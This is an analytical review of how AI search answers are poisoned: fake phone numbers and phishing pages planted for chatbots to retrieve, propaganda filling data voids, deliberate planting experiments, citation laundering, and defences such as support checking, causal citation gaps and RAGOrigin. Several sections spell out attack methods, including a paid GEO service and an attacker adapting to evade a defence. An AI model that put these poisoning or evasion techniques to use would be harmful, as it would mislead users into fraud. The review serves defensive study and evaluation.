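Scammers were posting fake support numbers online before AI search existed. *Dial F for Fraud*, a report by Graphika, a company that investigates online deception, traces one such number back to at least November 2016. Graphika found PDF files planted on 14 websites that scammers had probably hacked, including local government portals and university pages. The files repeated fake numbers for payment services such as Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App, along with phrases people search for. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, then presented the 2016 number as a main contact for Apple Pay, mixed in with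 genuine advice. The scammers targeted people who wanted to report a fraud, so some callers would already have been victims.

In December 2025 the security company Aurascape described a similar campaign against airline customers. Its researchers asked Perplexity for the official Emirates reservations number and were given a scam call centre's number, labelled as the official line. A question about booking with British Airways produced the same number, described as "commonly used". Google's AI Overview gave several false Emirates numbers with step-by-step booking instructions. The scammers had put PDFs and web pages on hacked government and university sites and filled YouTube descriptions and Yelp reviews with airline names and phone numbers. They wrote much of this text as short questions and answers, which a model can copy almost unchanged.

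Aurascape believes this was the first real campaign of its kind, but most of the techniques come from ordinary search spam. ZeroFox, another security company, found fake contact details on several university sites and a state gambling regulator's site, and calls the methods classic search-engine poisoning. It also says that Gemini and Copilot score sources by domain and rate .gov and .edu addresses as more trustworthy. That would fit the preference for government sources that Schuster and colleagues measured. But ordinary search engines favour established domains too, so the pages may have succeeded because of the search step rather than the model. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) describes a report that attributes the false numbers mainly to obscure websites, so a respected host may be helpful but not necessary.

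The largest claimed campaign is Dark Sourcery, which the Israeli researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz made public in September 2026. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские специалисты выявили кампанию внедрения фальшивых контактных данных в ИИ-платформы* (2026), their software checked English-language answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overview, and the sources behind them. It counted an attack when an answer gave a wrong phone number, email or web address and relied on a source apparently created to mislead.

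By this definition, the researchers found attacks involving 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Bank of America, and tens of thousands of malicious pages. Scammers had posted the pages on Instagram, Medium, GitHub Pages, university sites and the website of a New Zealand mental health charity. Many of the pages dealt with cancelled flights, refunds and locked bank accounts, which are problems people are in a hurry to solve. Callers reached a convincing call centre that overcharged them for a supposedly real service or stole their login details or money.

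The second half of the definition matters because chatbots get phone numbers wrong even without an attacker, and an outdated number is a nuisance rather than fraud. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, by the marketing firm Seer Interactive, seems to apply its headline figure only to customer service numbers, since even ChatGPT, the least accurate model it tested, was right 68% of the time overall. The Dark Sourcery software had to infer each page's purpose, and some of those inferences may be wrong.

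The total of 374 brands also says little about how often users see a false number. The researchers themselves stressed that most attacks did not recur every time they asked the same question. If a question produces a false number with probability p, and researchers ask it n times, then:

P(at least one false answer) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt had a 1% chance of putting a brand on the list of affected brands, a hypothetical figure, the brand would have about a 10% chance of being listed after 10 attempts and a 95% chance after 300. The number of brands listed therefore depends heavily on how many attempts the researchers made.

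Aurascape and Graphika document false AI answers, but neither documents a caller who lost money because of one. NEWSru.co.il describes the call centres' methods but does not report how many people reached them through an AI answer.

### Phishing pages and fake shops

A false web address gives users a little more to inspect than a false phone number does. Researchers can also test web addresses in bulk, because security companies keep lists of known malicious sites.

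In the 2025 test described earlier, Netcraft asked for login pages and mostly found wrong addresses that nobody was using. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) reports a new test in which the bad links led to live sites that attackers controlled. Antipov's *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (2026) summarises a larger test in which Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, asked shopping questions.

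| | Netcraft, June 2026 | Podqi, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Engines | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity |
| Questions | Account and login pages of large banks and retailers | Shops, other sellers and regional sites for 151 brands |
| Answers collected | 2,905 | 6,795 |
| What counted | A link to a malicious site | Any mention of a risky shop, even in a warning |
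| Share of answers | 1.7% | About 9% |

Netcraft's 1.7% amounts to about 49 answers. Across all answers, about 58 of the 20,706 links (0.28%) were malicious, so a typical affected answer had one bad link among roughly seven. People don't pick links at random, so their chance of clicking the bad one may be higher than one in seven. In one Copilot answer, the first link led to a fake Wells Fargo login page. The fake Wells Fargo site mentioned earlier, which Perplexity recommended, was made with Google's free website builder and appeared above the real one, according to Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*.

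Netcraft concludes that the danger has moved from web addresses that models invent to malicious pages that they retrieve. That may be right, but its 2025 test used assistants that did not browse the web, and its 2026 test used ones that did. Much of the difference in results could come from the kind of product tested.

It's also unclear how many of these sites' owners had AI in mind, since ordinary phishing pages could turn up in AI answers just because they turn up in web searches. Netcraft expects scammers to adopt generative engine optimisation and cites a Fudan University study of answer engines. According to Netcraft, the engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional search-spam attacks, while techniques designed for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached answers. If the doubling applies to the 0.22% that got past the filters, the resulting rate is still below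 0.5%.

Podqi's figure is higher because it defined risky shops more broadly, including suspected sellers of counterfeits and abandoned domains, which are harmless until a scammer buys them. When the engines mentioned a risky shop, they recommended it 57% of the time, mentioned it without a warning 34% of the time, and advised against it 9% of the time. So they recommended a risky shop in about 5% of all answers. Risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, compared with 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Perplexity called one unrelated site the official store of the clothing brand Stüssy and said its goods were genuine.

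Questions about regional shops and international delivery were the riskiest, at 16%. The engine sometimes made up a regional site for a brand that had none. Smaller brands fared about twice as badly as well-known ones. Both results make sense if engines go wrong mostly where there is little genuine material to find. This lack of material is also one of the main explanations for how propaganda gets into answers.

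### A fraud case with alleged victims

The best evidence linking false AI answers to lost money comes from an American criminal case described in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026). The FBI alleges that an Oregon man posed as a San Francisco 49ers football player on dating apps, and that he and an accomplice who played his financial adviser took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women through fake investments.

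The man had posted about his supposed career on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn. Some of the women grew suspicious and looked him up online. According to a court document, search engines and AI "occasionally" showed results indicating that he was a real 49ers player. He also posted a screenshot of a Google AI Overview that listed him as a wide receiver for the team, so the false answer itself became a trust cue.

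These are charges, and nobody has been convicted on the evidence described. According to Fortune (2026), the alleged scheme began in February 2022, before Google offered AI Overviews, so it didn't depend on them. The headline's "poisoned" may also go too far, because the man could have written his posts purely to impress the women. But the case shows why telling people to check can fail, because these women did check, and what they found came from the man's own posts.

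Experienced researchers can run into the same problem. Elliott (2026), in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, describes how AI answers that drew on a real company's fictional website led him to think he had missed something major in a story. The phone numbers listed for a multinational oil storage company were a sign that something was off, because they also belonged to a baklava caterer in Houston, a taxi service near Dallas and a gynaecologist's office.

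### Propaganda and gaps in coverage

The best-known argument about propaganda in AI answers concerns the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Alyukov and colleagues replied later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* with their own small audit of four chatbots, in which about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and about 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites.

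The choice of questions probably accounts for much of the gap. NewsGuard asked chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had already spread, first neutrally, then in a way that assumed the story was true, and then as someone who wanted help spreading it. This is a reasonable stress test of how chatbots handle known falsehoods, but few ordinary users ask such questions. Neither rate is an estimate of how often the public sees Russian propaganda in AI answers.

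The two sides also disagree about the cause. One view is that the network floods the web with so much material that models absorb or retrieve it. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, summarise the opposing view, that the cause is data voids, or subjects on which little reliable material exists. If a user asks about an obscure rumour that only Kremlin-linked sites have covered, a search will return those sites regardless of how much else they publish.

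False claims should appear even in answers on well-covered subjects if volume alone is enough, but cluster where reliable sources are missing if voids are the cause. Both can contribute, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids by chance. The distinction matters for answer engines because removing duplicate articles would help against flooding but not on a subject where the only available page is false.

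Other governments' contractors have tried similar methods. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a website that posed as an American think tank and published about a hundred reports, totaling over half a million words, in nine days. Seventy-three appeared within two days, and none of the reports had a named author. An advertising firm had created the site, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. According to *The Guardian*, the aim was to get chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments.

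The money and the output are good evidence of intent, but they do not show success, because the column does not measure whether any chatbot's answers changed. The column also warns that false information, once collected, stays in a model's training data permanently, where its source is no longer visible. However, developers filter their training data, and nobody outside the companies can easily tell whether these reports got through.

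### Planting facts on purpose

Researchers can be sure who wrote a false page if they plant it themselves. Guerra and colleagues created 56 data voids, published one page for each, and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about them. In one of their examples, a parent hears about a supplement called Ulvexa in an online forum and asks whether it is safe for children. If the name is new, the seller may have written everything online about it.

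The planted page appeared in 31% of the tests, and in nearly all of these the answer both used the page's content and linked to it. It appeared in 42.3% of tests when it was on an established domain or on a new one that the researchers had submitted to search engines. Sceptical questions helped only slightly. The researchers found no large differences between models, though they could have missed smaller ones with their sample.

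"Appeared" is a generous definition of success because it includes bare links and answers that warned the user. But only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited the planted material flagged it, so about 22% of all tests produced an answer that used or cited the page without a warning. The experiment also assumes that the user already knows the attacker's term and asks about it. The study doesn't measure how hard it is to persuade people to do that.

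Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, studied where someone could publish to be cited in AI answers. They collected 17,211 citations from ten Chinese and Western answer engines. The most-cited domains differed between engines, and each engine's top 20 received between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations. The researchers then tested 22 publishing platforms connected to frequently cited domains. On 15 of them, a newcomer could open an account and post with little or moderate difficulty.

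Next, the researchers invented a concept that did not appear anywhere on the web and posted about it on platforms that the engines often cited. Within seven days, eight of the ten engines had cited the posts. The fastest took 24 hours and the slowest more than five days. In the most affected case, details the researchers had planted appeared in 65.7% of later answers.

The choice of platform mattered far more than the number of posts. In comparisons between matched topics, a single article on a favoured platform did better than over 20 posts on less favoured ones. Even 40 posts on the researchers' own WordPress site went uncited for a week. Guerra and colleagues found that one page on a site the attacker controlled was often enough, which looks inconsistent with this result. The sites' visibility to search engines may explain the difference, since Guerra and colleagues also did much better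 with established or manually submitted domains.

Liu and colleagues also paid a commercial GEO provider $14 to promote another invented research topic. The provider published 13 posts on five platforms in 28 minutes, and one answer engine cited a post within an hour. This single purchase shows that such a service exists and can work, but not how often it works. The researchers don't claim they can manipulate arbitrary answers. Their invented concepts had no competing sources, whereas the seller of a recalled heater would have to compete with the manufacturer and the safety agency.

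Amateurs have managed something similar. Netcraft describes a technology journalist who, in February 2026, published one page on his own site claiming to be the best hot dog eater in his profession. Several major AI search products repeated the claim. Few other pages had probably covered the topic, which made it an almost perfect data void.

The Reddit hoax of June 2026 was more elaborate. Antipov (2026) reports in *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* that members of the forum r/poisonai invented a story that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies after biting Donald Trump and infecting him. They posted fake condolences and screenshots and commented as though the deaths were real. Later, a site posing as a local newspaper carried a similar story. DuckDuckGo's AI told users that Trump had died of rabies that month, shortly after Vance, and Brave's AI repeated the claim about Vance.

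A data void can exist even for people as well known as Trump and Vance, because reliable outlets don't normally publish articles confirming that a living president has not died of rabies. A search for the rumour would have found mainly the hoaxers' pages, which seemed to agree with one another. Much like the planted pages in SearchGEO, they formed a synthetic consensus, but on the live web.

### Why successes don't give a rate

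All of these cases show that a false claim can reach an AI answer. How much harm that causes depends on three things, and most studies measure only the second:

Share of questions that lead to harm = P(user asks a targeted question) × P(answer repeats the falsehood, given that question) × P(user acts on it, given that answer)

Suppose that one question in 200 (a made-up figure) asks for a login page, and that 1.7% of the answers to those questions contain a malicious link. Then about one in 12,000 of all answers would contain such a link, before considering whether anyone clicks it. A service that handles a billion questions a day would give 85,000 of these dangerous answers daily. A low rate can therefore still be a serious problem, and the same data can support an alarming headline or a calming one.

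Reports of single successes are even harder to interpret, for the same reason as the demonstrations against Copilot and ChatGPT. Articles about the rabies hoax name the engines that repeated it but leave out people who asked elsewhere and got a sensible answer. The study by Liu and colleagues is more informative, partly because it reports the posts that were not cited.

Security vendors have a further reason to publish successes. Netcraft advises brands to monitor AI answers for scams and to get the scammers' sites removed, which are services it sells. Podqi sells brand protection, and Graphika's article ends by offering a demonstration of its platform. A commercial motive can influence which questions a company asks and what it counts as dangerous, but it doesn't make the information false, and customers do need it. The most useful vendor figures, such as Netcraft's 1.7%, come with a stated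 number of answers and a clear definition.

Repeat tests can also give different results, so any percentage from these studies applies only to the time of testing. Gizmodo tried some queries after Aurascape published its findings and got no fake numbers. In Podqi's study, the share of answers with risky shops fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds in the same month. The engines may have improved, or the search results may have changed on their own.

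### How the companies responded

The Dark Sourcery researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), Google replied that this kind of misinformation was outside its vulnerability disclosure programme. OpenAI closed the report because the researchers could not reproduce the results reliably. OpenAI had also told Permiso at first that it could not reproduce the fake account alert.

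Both replies follow from the usual way of handling security bugs, in which a researcher shows that a fault occurs and an engineer confirms it. A poisoned source doesn't fit that process well, because the software works as designed and the false number may appear in only one answer out of 50. A single attempt to reproduce the error would usually miss it, yet it could still mislead thousands of people. The company needs to run the same question many times and track how often the false number appears, as it would for any other kind of error.

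In response to Podqi's findings, Google and OpenAI said they were continuing to improve accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its good results in independent tests and acknowledged that no service is perfectly accurate. After the rabies hoax, DuckDuckGo admitted the error and corrected the answer. Brave replied that search engines, with or without AI, are not "oracles of truth" and that users should check the sources themselves. Checking the sources would not have helped much in this case, because the user would have found a forum full of mourners and what looked like a local newspaper.

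Perplexity's answer had also changed by the time Gizmodo asked for the Emirates number. The new answer was that several conflicting numbers were circulating, many of them belonging to third parties, and that the safest course was to use the airline's website. Perplexity still gave no number when the reporter pressed for one. This stops the scam for anyone who follows the advice, but a stranded passenger has to look up the number on the airline's site.

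## Checking whether a cited source supports and produced the claim

When Perplexity told users to get the airline's number from its website, it left the checking to them. Many people won't do it, so developers have looked for ways to check citations automatically or to make checking by hand quicker. There are four main methods:

| Method | What it needs | What it produces | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
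| Support checking | The answer and the cited text | A verdict or score for each claim | Another model call, sometimes under half a second |
| System-generated quotation | The source documents | Passages that software has copied out | Slightly more text for the model to process |
| Causal checking | The sources and a way to rerun the model | Each source's influence on the answer | One more run for each source |
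| Claim-and-evidence display | Claims matched to source passages | Evidence a person can judge | The reader's time |

### Support checking

In support checking, software splits an answer into claims, pairs each claim with the text it cites, and has a model judge whether the text supports the claim.

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a commercial version of this check. A developer sends an answer and up to 200 reference passages. The service treats each sentence as one claim and returns the passages that support it, and an overall score from 0 to 1 that roughly reflects the share of supported claims. It takes less than half a second, so a chatbot can use it on every answer. A sentence with only partial support fails, so "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" gets no citation in a test about *Titanic*, although Winslet was in the film.

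This strictness would help with the laundered recall answer described earlier, which credited the safety agency with saying that only 2023 heaters were affected. The agency's notice lists 2023 and 2024 heaters, so an accurate checker would reject the claim.

Treating each sentence as one claim is simple, but one wrong detail then makes the whole sentence fail. Splitting a sentence into smaller claims can remove context needed to check them. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), a sentence about Albert Einstein is split into two claims, the second of which is that "he" received the Nobel Prize in 1921. A checker can't verify this without knowing who "he" is, so the software replaces "he" with Einstein's name.

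Models can judge support fairly well when the evidence is short. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two people and a model label the same 70 pairs of claims and quotations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the two people was 0.86 and 0.81, about the same as their agreement with each other (0.85). However, both people co-wrote the paper, and two other models agreed less closely with the first model (0.79 and 0.65).

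Guo, whose work on citation laundering appeared earlier, got much worse results. A separate model checked 49 cited answers from an unattacked system and rejected 29 (59%). Many of the errors involved sentences such as "this information is from source 2", which contain no factual claim to check. Ignoring such sentences would create a loophole, because the attack plants a sentence of this kind.

Guo counts all 29 rejected citations as legitimate. But the main test model was often wrong even without an attack, so the checker may have been right to reject some of them. The 59% figure therefore probably overestimates the checker's own errors.

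The same checker rejected 11 of the 13 laundered answers from Guo's strongest attack. Guo nevertheless argues that support checking can't solve the problem even in principle, because it examines only the cited source. This seems too strong. By definition, the trusted source in a laundering attack doesn't support the false claim, so an accurate checker would reject every laundered citation. In this test, though, a rejection was weak evidence of laundering, because the checker was only about 1.4 times as likely to reject a laundered answer as an ordinary one. Support checking also can't identify the page the false claim came from.

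Google Cloud also lets developers label each passage with details such as its author. If a passage about Toronto is labelled "Wikipedia", a claim that credits Wikipedia passes, while one that credits the Government of Ontario gets a lower score. This could catch a claim that names the wrong organisation, if the label is accurate. But if the developer copies labels from web pages, whoever wrote a page also controls its label.

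### Quotations that software copies

A model that writes out a quotation can change or invent the words. Software can prevent this by copying the quotation directly from the source. The programmer Simon Willison traces the idea to Matt Yeung, who called it "deterministic quoting" in 2024, and notes that building it used to take complex code.

Anthropic's version has the model point to sentences, which software then copies out. For plain text, each pointer gives the positions of the first and last characters. For PDFs, it gives page numbers, and the model can't cite images, or scanned pages that have no readable text. The model has slightly more text to process, but developers don't pay for the copied words as output. Anthropic reports that in its own tests the feature found more of the right citations and fewer wrong ones than prompting alone, but gives no figures.

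The feature doesn't guarantee a citation for every claim. Anthropic tells developers who extract data from documents to check that each value has a citation, and warns that asking only for structured data may produce few citations or none.

A genuine quotation can also be too short to support its claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, gave them sections of four medical guidelines, and told them to attach an exact quotation to every claim. These models copied the words themselves, and software checked each quotation against the source. A judge model assessed whether the quotations supported every detail of the claim. If they supported only part of it, the judge looked for the missing evidence in the sections the answering model had been given.

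| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims that the quotations fully supported | The same, after adding missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 almost never misquoted, but its quotations fully supported little more than a third of its claims. In one answer it recommended low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but the quotation gave only the dose and the purpose. Most of the failures involved added details like the starting week. In others, the model made a recommendation sound stronger than it was or applied it to too many patients. Claude did worse than GPT-5.4 partly because its sentences were longer, but it also did worse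 on sentences of similar length.

Most of the missing evidence was in the guidelines, so the models were usually quoting too little rather than making things up. Explicitly telling them to support every point helped most of them but did not eliminate the problem. The answers were also unusually easy to support because the researchers generated the questions from the guidelines.

Even an exact quotation can mislead if the model chooses where to cut it. Suppose an agency's notice reads "The recall covers heaters made in 2023 and 2024." The model could quote only the words "The recall covers heaters made in 2023", which would pass any test for copying but leave out the 2024 heaters. Software that copies whole sentences prevents this cut, but the model can still leave out the next sentence, which might contain an exception.

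A test for exact copying can also reject honest quotations. *GRACE* (2026), which presents a set of questions about Canadian law, found that a model often joined the opening words of a legal provision to the one subparagraph that applied. The resulting quotation did not appear in the act as a continuous passage, although all its words did. *GRACE* therefore accepted quotations whose fragments all appeared in the act and removed questions where any fragment was missing. This rule suits statutes, which people often quote that way, but it would also let someone join fragments from different parts of a notice to change its meaning.

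*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) compared simply asking a model for quotations with two ways of making the quotations exact. The first restricts the model as it writes, so that each word inside a quotation must continue a passage in the source. The second lets the model write freely, then replaces any inexact quotation with the most similar passage in the cited document.

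The quotations were scored on how well they matched the passages that contained the answer. On one set of general questions, a small model's score rose from 12.8 out of 100 with a plain request to 55.1 with restricted writing and 61.9 with replacement. But on biomedical questions, another small model's score fell from 28.8 to about 21 with either method, so forcing a model to copy real text doesn't ensure that it quotes the passage containing the answer.

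Software that replaces quotations afterwards can also hide a sign of error, because it will swap an invented quotation for a real sentence that resembles it. Guo similarly argues that tools that repair citations can leave a false answer in place with a better-looking source.

### Removing sources to see what changes

Neither of these methods tests citation faithfulness, and asking the model which source it relied on is not a reliable test either. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B a set of documents for each of 200 questions and asked which one would change its decision most if removed. The researchers then removed each document in turn and found that the model had named the right document only 26% of the time.

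Causal checking skips the question and uses the removals. The operator runs the model with all the sources, then again without each one, and compares the probabilities it gives to possible answers. Guo defines a source's influence as the divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

Influence of source i = D(answers with all sources ‖ answers without source i)

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × ln[P(a) ÷ Q(a)], summed over the possible answers a

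D is zero if removing the source changes nothing, and grows as the answer changes more. Suppose the model gives "only 2023 heaters" a 90% chance and "2023 and 2024" a 10% chance with the seller's buying guide, but 5% and 95% without it. The guide's influence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.05) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.95), or about 2.4. In practice, Guo adds up the divergence word by word and leaves out the citation markers, so that the result reflects the answer's content.

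The causal citation gap compares the strongest source with the cited one:

Causal citation gap = largest influence − influence of the cited source

For example, the manufacturer's statement has an influence of 0.1, the agency's notice 0.2 and the seller's guide 4.5. If the answer cites the agency's notice, the gap is 4.5 − 0.2 = 4.3, so the model has credited a source that hardly affected the answer. If it cites the seller's guide, the gap is zero.

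*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses a simpler score, the probability of the claim with the document minus its probability without it. In the example with two possible answers, the guide would score 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. This score is easier to interpret, and it measures the effect on the claim the user will read, while Guo's measure also counts changes in the rest of the answer.

### How well the gap detects laundering

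Guo used the gap to build a defence. The operator first measures the gap on ordinary answers and sets a threshold that about 95% of them don't exceed, which was zero for the main test model. If a new answer's gap exceeds the threshold, the system removes the most influential source and answers again. With three sources, the defence takes four runs of the model, or sometimes three with a shortcut. It also requires the model's word probabilities, which ordinary users don't see.

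| Attack | Laundered answers caught | False-positive rate | Laundering before | Laundering after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes instructions to the model | 77% (10 of 13) | 6% | 13% | 3% |
| Strongest attack without instructions | 46% (6 of 13) | 15% | 13% | 7% |
| A plain false claim | 33% (2 of 6) | 11% | 6% | 4% |

When the system removed the source, the correct answer returned in about 40% of the flagged cases. Accuracy without an attack did not change. There were so few laundered answers that one more or one fewer would noticeably change the percentages.

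Guo's definition explains the misses in the middle row. In 7 of those 13 answers, the cited source had the largest influence, so the gap was zero and the method could not flag them. It flagged the other six. The seven citations are honest by Guo's measure, but the reader still sees a false claim credited to a source that doesn't support it. Support checking is designed to catch that error, so the two methods could work well together, although Guo didn't test the combination.

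The false-positive rates differ between attacks, so they seem to come from answers produced under attack. On ordinary traffic, the threshold should limit false alarms to about 5%, which is still a lot if laundering is rare. If, hypothetically, 1 in 1,000 cited answers were laundered, 10,000 answers would produce about 5 correct alarms and up to 500 false ones. Each false alarm would remove the source that had contributed most to the answer.

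The method also transferred poorly to other models, and Guo concludes that it helps most where operators need it least. With Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, which readily cite sources, the gap was often large even without an attack. A threshold based on their ordinary answers was too high to catch any attacks, and a threshold of zero gave false-positive rates of 28% to 45%.

Guo then tested the defence against an attacker who knows about it. The attacker's page quotes the opening of the trusted source, so the answer depends partly on that source. Laundering rose from 13% to 21% before the defence was applied and from 7% to 12% after. The attacker gained mainly by producing more laundered answers, since the share that the defence caught hardly changed, falling from 46% to 43%.

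More generally, removing one source at a time can make each planted page appear to have little influence when several make the same claim, as in synthetic consensus. If there are three such pages, removing one leaves two to support the claim. Guo mentions the general problem of several sources jointly producing an answer but does not solve it.

A small gap can also mean that no source influenced the answer. If a model answers from memory, removing any source changes almost nothing, so every source's influence is close to zero, and so is the gap. The operator therefore also has to check that the cited source's influence is well above zero before concluding that it produced the claim.

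### Tracing a false answer afterwards

Other tracing methods run after something has gone wrong. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGOrigin, which starts when a user reports a wrong answer. The operator supplies the question, the wrong answer and the document store, but doesn't need access to the model's internals.

To narrow the search, RAGOrigin first ranks the documents by similarity to the question, divides them into groups and gives the model one group at a time. If the model repeats the wrong answer, that group probably contains planted text. The search stops once the model has given a different answer for enough groups, so RAGOrigin doesn't have to test millions of documents.

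RAGOrigin then scores each remaining document on how similar the search system rates it to the question, how closely its meaning matches the question, and how strongly it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. It averages these scores and sorts the documents into two clusters, so nobody has to guess how many the attacker planted. Its reported accuracy was high against 15 attacks on seven datasets, one with 16.7 million texts.

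The table compares it with other methods, based on how Guo and the RAGOrigin researchers describe them:

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Causal citation gap | Word probabilities and a run without each source | Misses sources that act together |
| TracLLM | Many runs with different parts of the input | Takes minutes per answer and ignores citations |
| MIRAGE | Access to the model's internals | Repeated text can distort the result |
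| RAGForensics | A reported error and the document store | Fails if the planted text doesn't resemble the answer |
| RAGOrigin | A reported error and the document store | Somebody has to notice the error first |

RAGOrigin suits a company that answers questions from its own documents, because the company can search all of them and delete what it finds. An answer engine that searches the web could probably apply the method to its records of retrieved pages, but it can't delete a page from somebody else's site. RAGOrigin also assumes that users report errors honestly. A seller could instead report correct answers as wrong to get the agency's notice removed.

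Proof-of-Use, described earlier, makes similar changes to the evidence, but during training.

### Showing people the evidence

People can also judge the evidence themselves if the software finds it for them. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this with 162 US adults. Each person reviewed 15 details, such as a study's location, that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw a language model's explanation.

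| Evidence shown | Time per correct judgment | Judgments that were correct | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| Explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the groups made very different kinds of mistakes. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, these averages imply that people caught about 74% of the errors with the full article, 81% with the paragraphs and only 40% with the explanation. The explanation group still did well overall because they accepted nearly all the correct answers.

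The researchers told the model to justify each answer, even the wrong ones, though it sometimes pointed out the error anyway. They told participants only that a different AI would check the answer. A neutral explanation might do less harm. Still, the result is consistent with the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

The extracted paragraphs saved time without a clear loss of accuracy, but they did not clearly help people catch more errors than the full article did. They seemed to work less well for answers that combined information from several parts of the article, where a few paragraphs could easily leave something out. That difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

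*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate display for questions about scientific papers. It splits both the answer and the papers into claims, matches them, and marks unsupported claims in the answer and claims from the papers that the answer left out. In an experiment, 26 NASA researchers edited text written by a language model, once with PaperTrail and once with ordinary citations that opened the source text.

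PaperTrail lowered participants' trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7, but they edited the text no more than they did with ordinary citations. On a scale where 1 means no changes, their final versions scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it. They also found PaperTrail harder to use. Participants had about 20 minutes for each task, which may not have been enough to learn a new display and act on what it showed.

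Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured how much people edited rather than whether they corrected errors, so a few well-chosen corrections would barely have affected the results. The software could also miss claims, which then couldn't appear in the display. In separate tests, it recovered 62% and 88% of the claims in two reference collections. So there is little evidence yet that matching claims to evidence helps people catch more errors than giving them the source does.

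### An accurate citation to a false page

All four methods compare an answer with its sources, so they can pass a false answer if a source is false. If an answer engine relies on the seller's denial of the recall and cites the seller's page, the citation passes support checking and the causal citation gap is zero. Software would copy the denial word for word, and a display would show it beside a matching claim.

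These tools work as their designers intended, so this isn't a fault in any of them. *Dr.Credit* (2026) instructs its citation checker to use only the supplied sources and not to judge their authority. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also warn that a fully supported claim may still be wrong, for instance because the guideline is out of date.

The checks may even favour the false page, because a sentence written to answer the user's question is easy to quote and match. An accurate answer might have to combine the agency's notice with a list of serial numbers, and a strict checker could reject it if either citation is missing. A developer who keeps only the answers with the highest support scores could therefore end up with the seller's version.

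RAGOrigin could trace the false answer to the seller's page, but only after someone who knew about the recall had reported it.

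## Establishing who published a source and how far to rely on it

An answer engine can accurately cite a page that is false, such as the heater seller's denial of the recall. To catch this, it has to evaluate the source itself, including who published it and whether the pages that agree with it come from other publishers.

### How hard it is to publish under a name

In *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) sort cited sources by how hard it would be for an attacker to publish on them. Anyone can post on a forum or set up a website, so the barrier for these sources is low. Media outlets and companies have a medium barrier because they usually have editors, and universities and governments have a high one. For questions about a political party, the party's own website counts separately as an official source.

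In September 2025 the researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 20 questions about each of nine Japanese and five American parties, five times each, and collected 4,200 answers. They first compared each cited domain with a list of the party's official domains. For other sites, they gave the web address and the domain's registration record to two AI systems and settled disagreements by hand. Official party sites supplied 61% to 63% of the citations in Japan and 27% to 44% in the United States.

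*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026) reports a second round from May 2026, which covered 3,861 answers about 13 parties and used a newer version of Gemini. GPT-5 took 67.2% of its American citations and 83.1% of its Japanese ones from official sites, and almost none from low-barrier sources. Claude took 16.5% and 53.7% from official sites. Gemini cited low-barrier sources most, in 12.9% of its American citations and 17.2% of its Japanese ones. The user's stated politics made little difference. The two rounds used different questions, so they don't show a trend.

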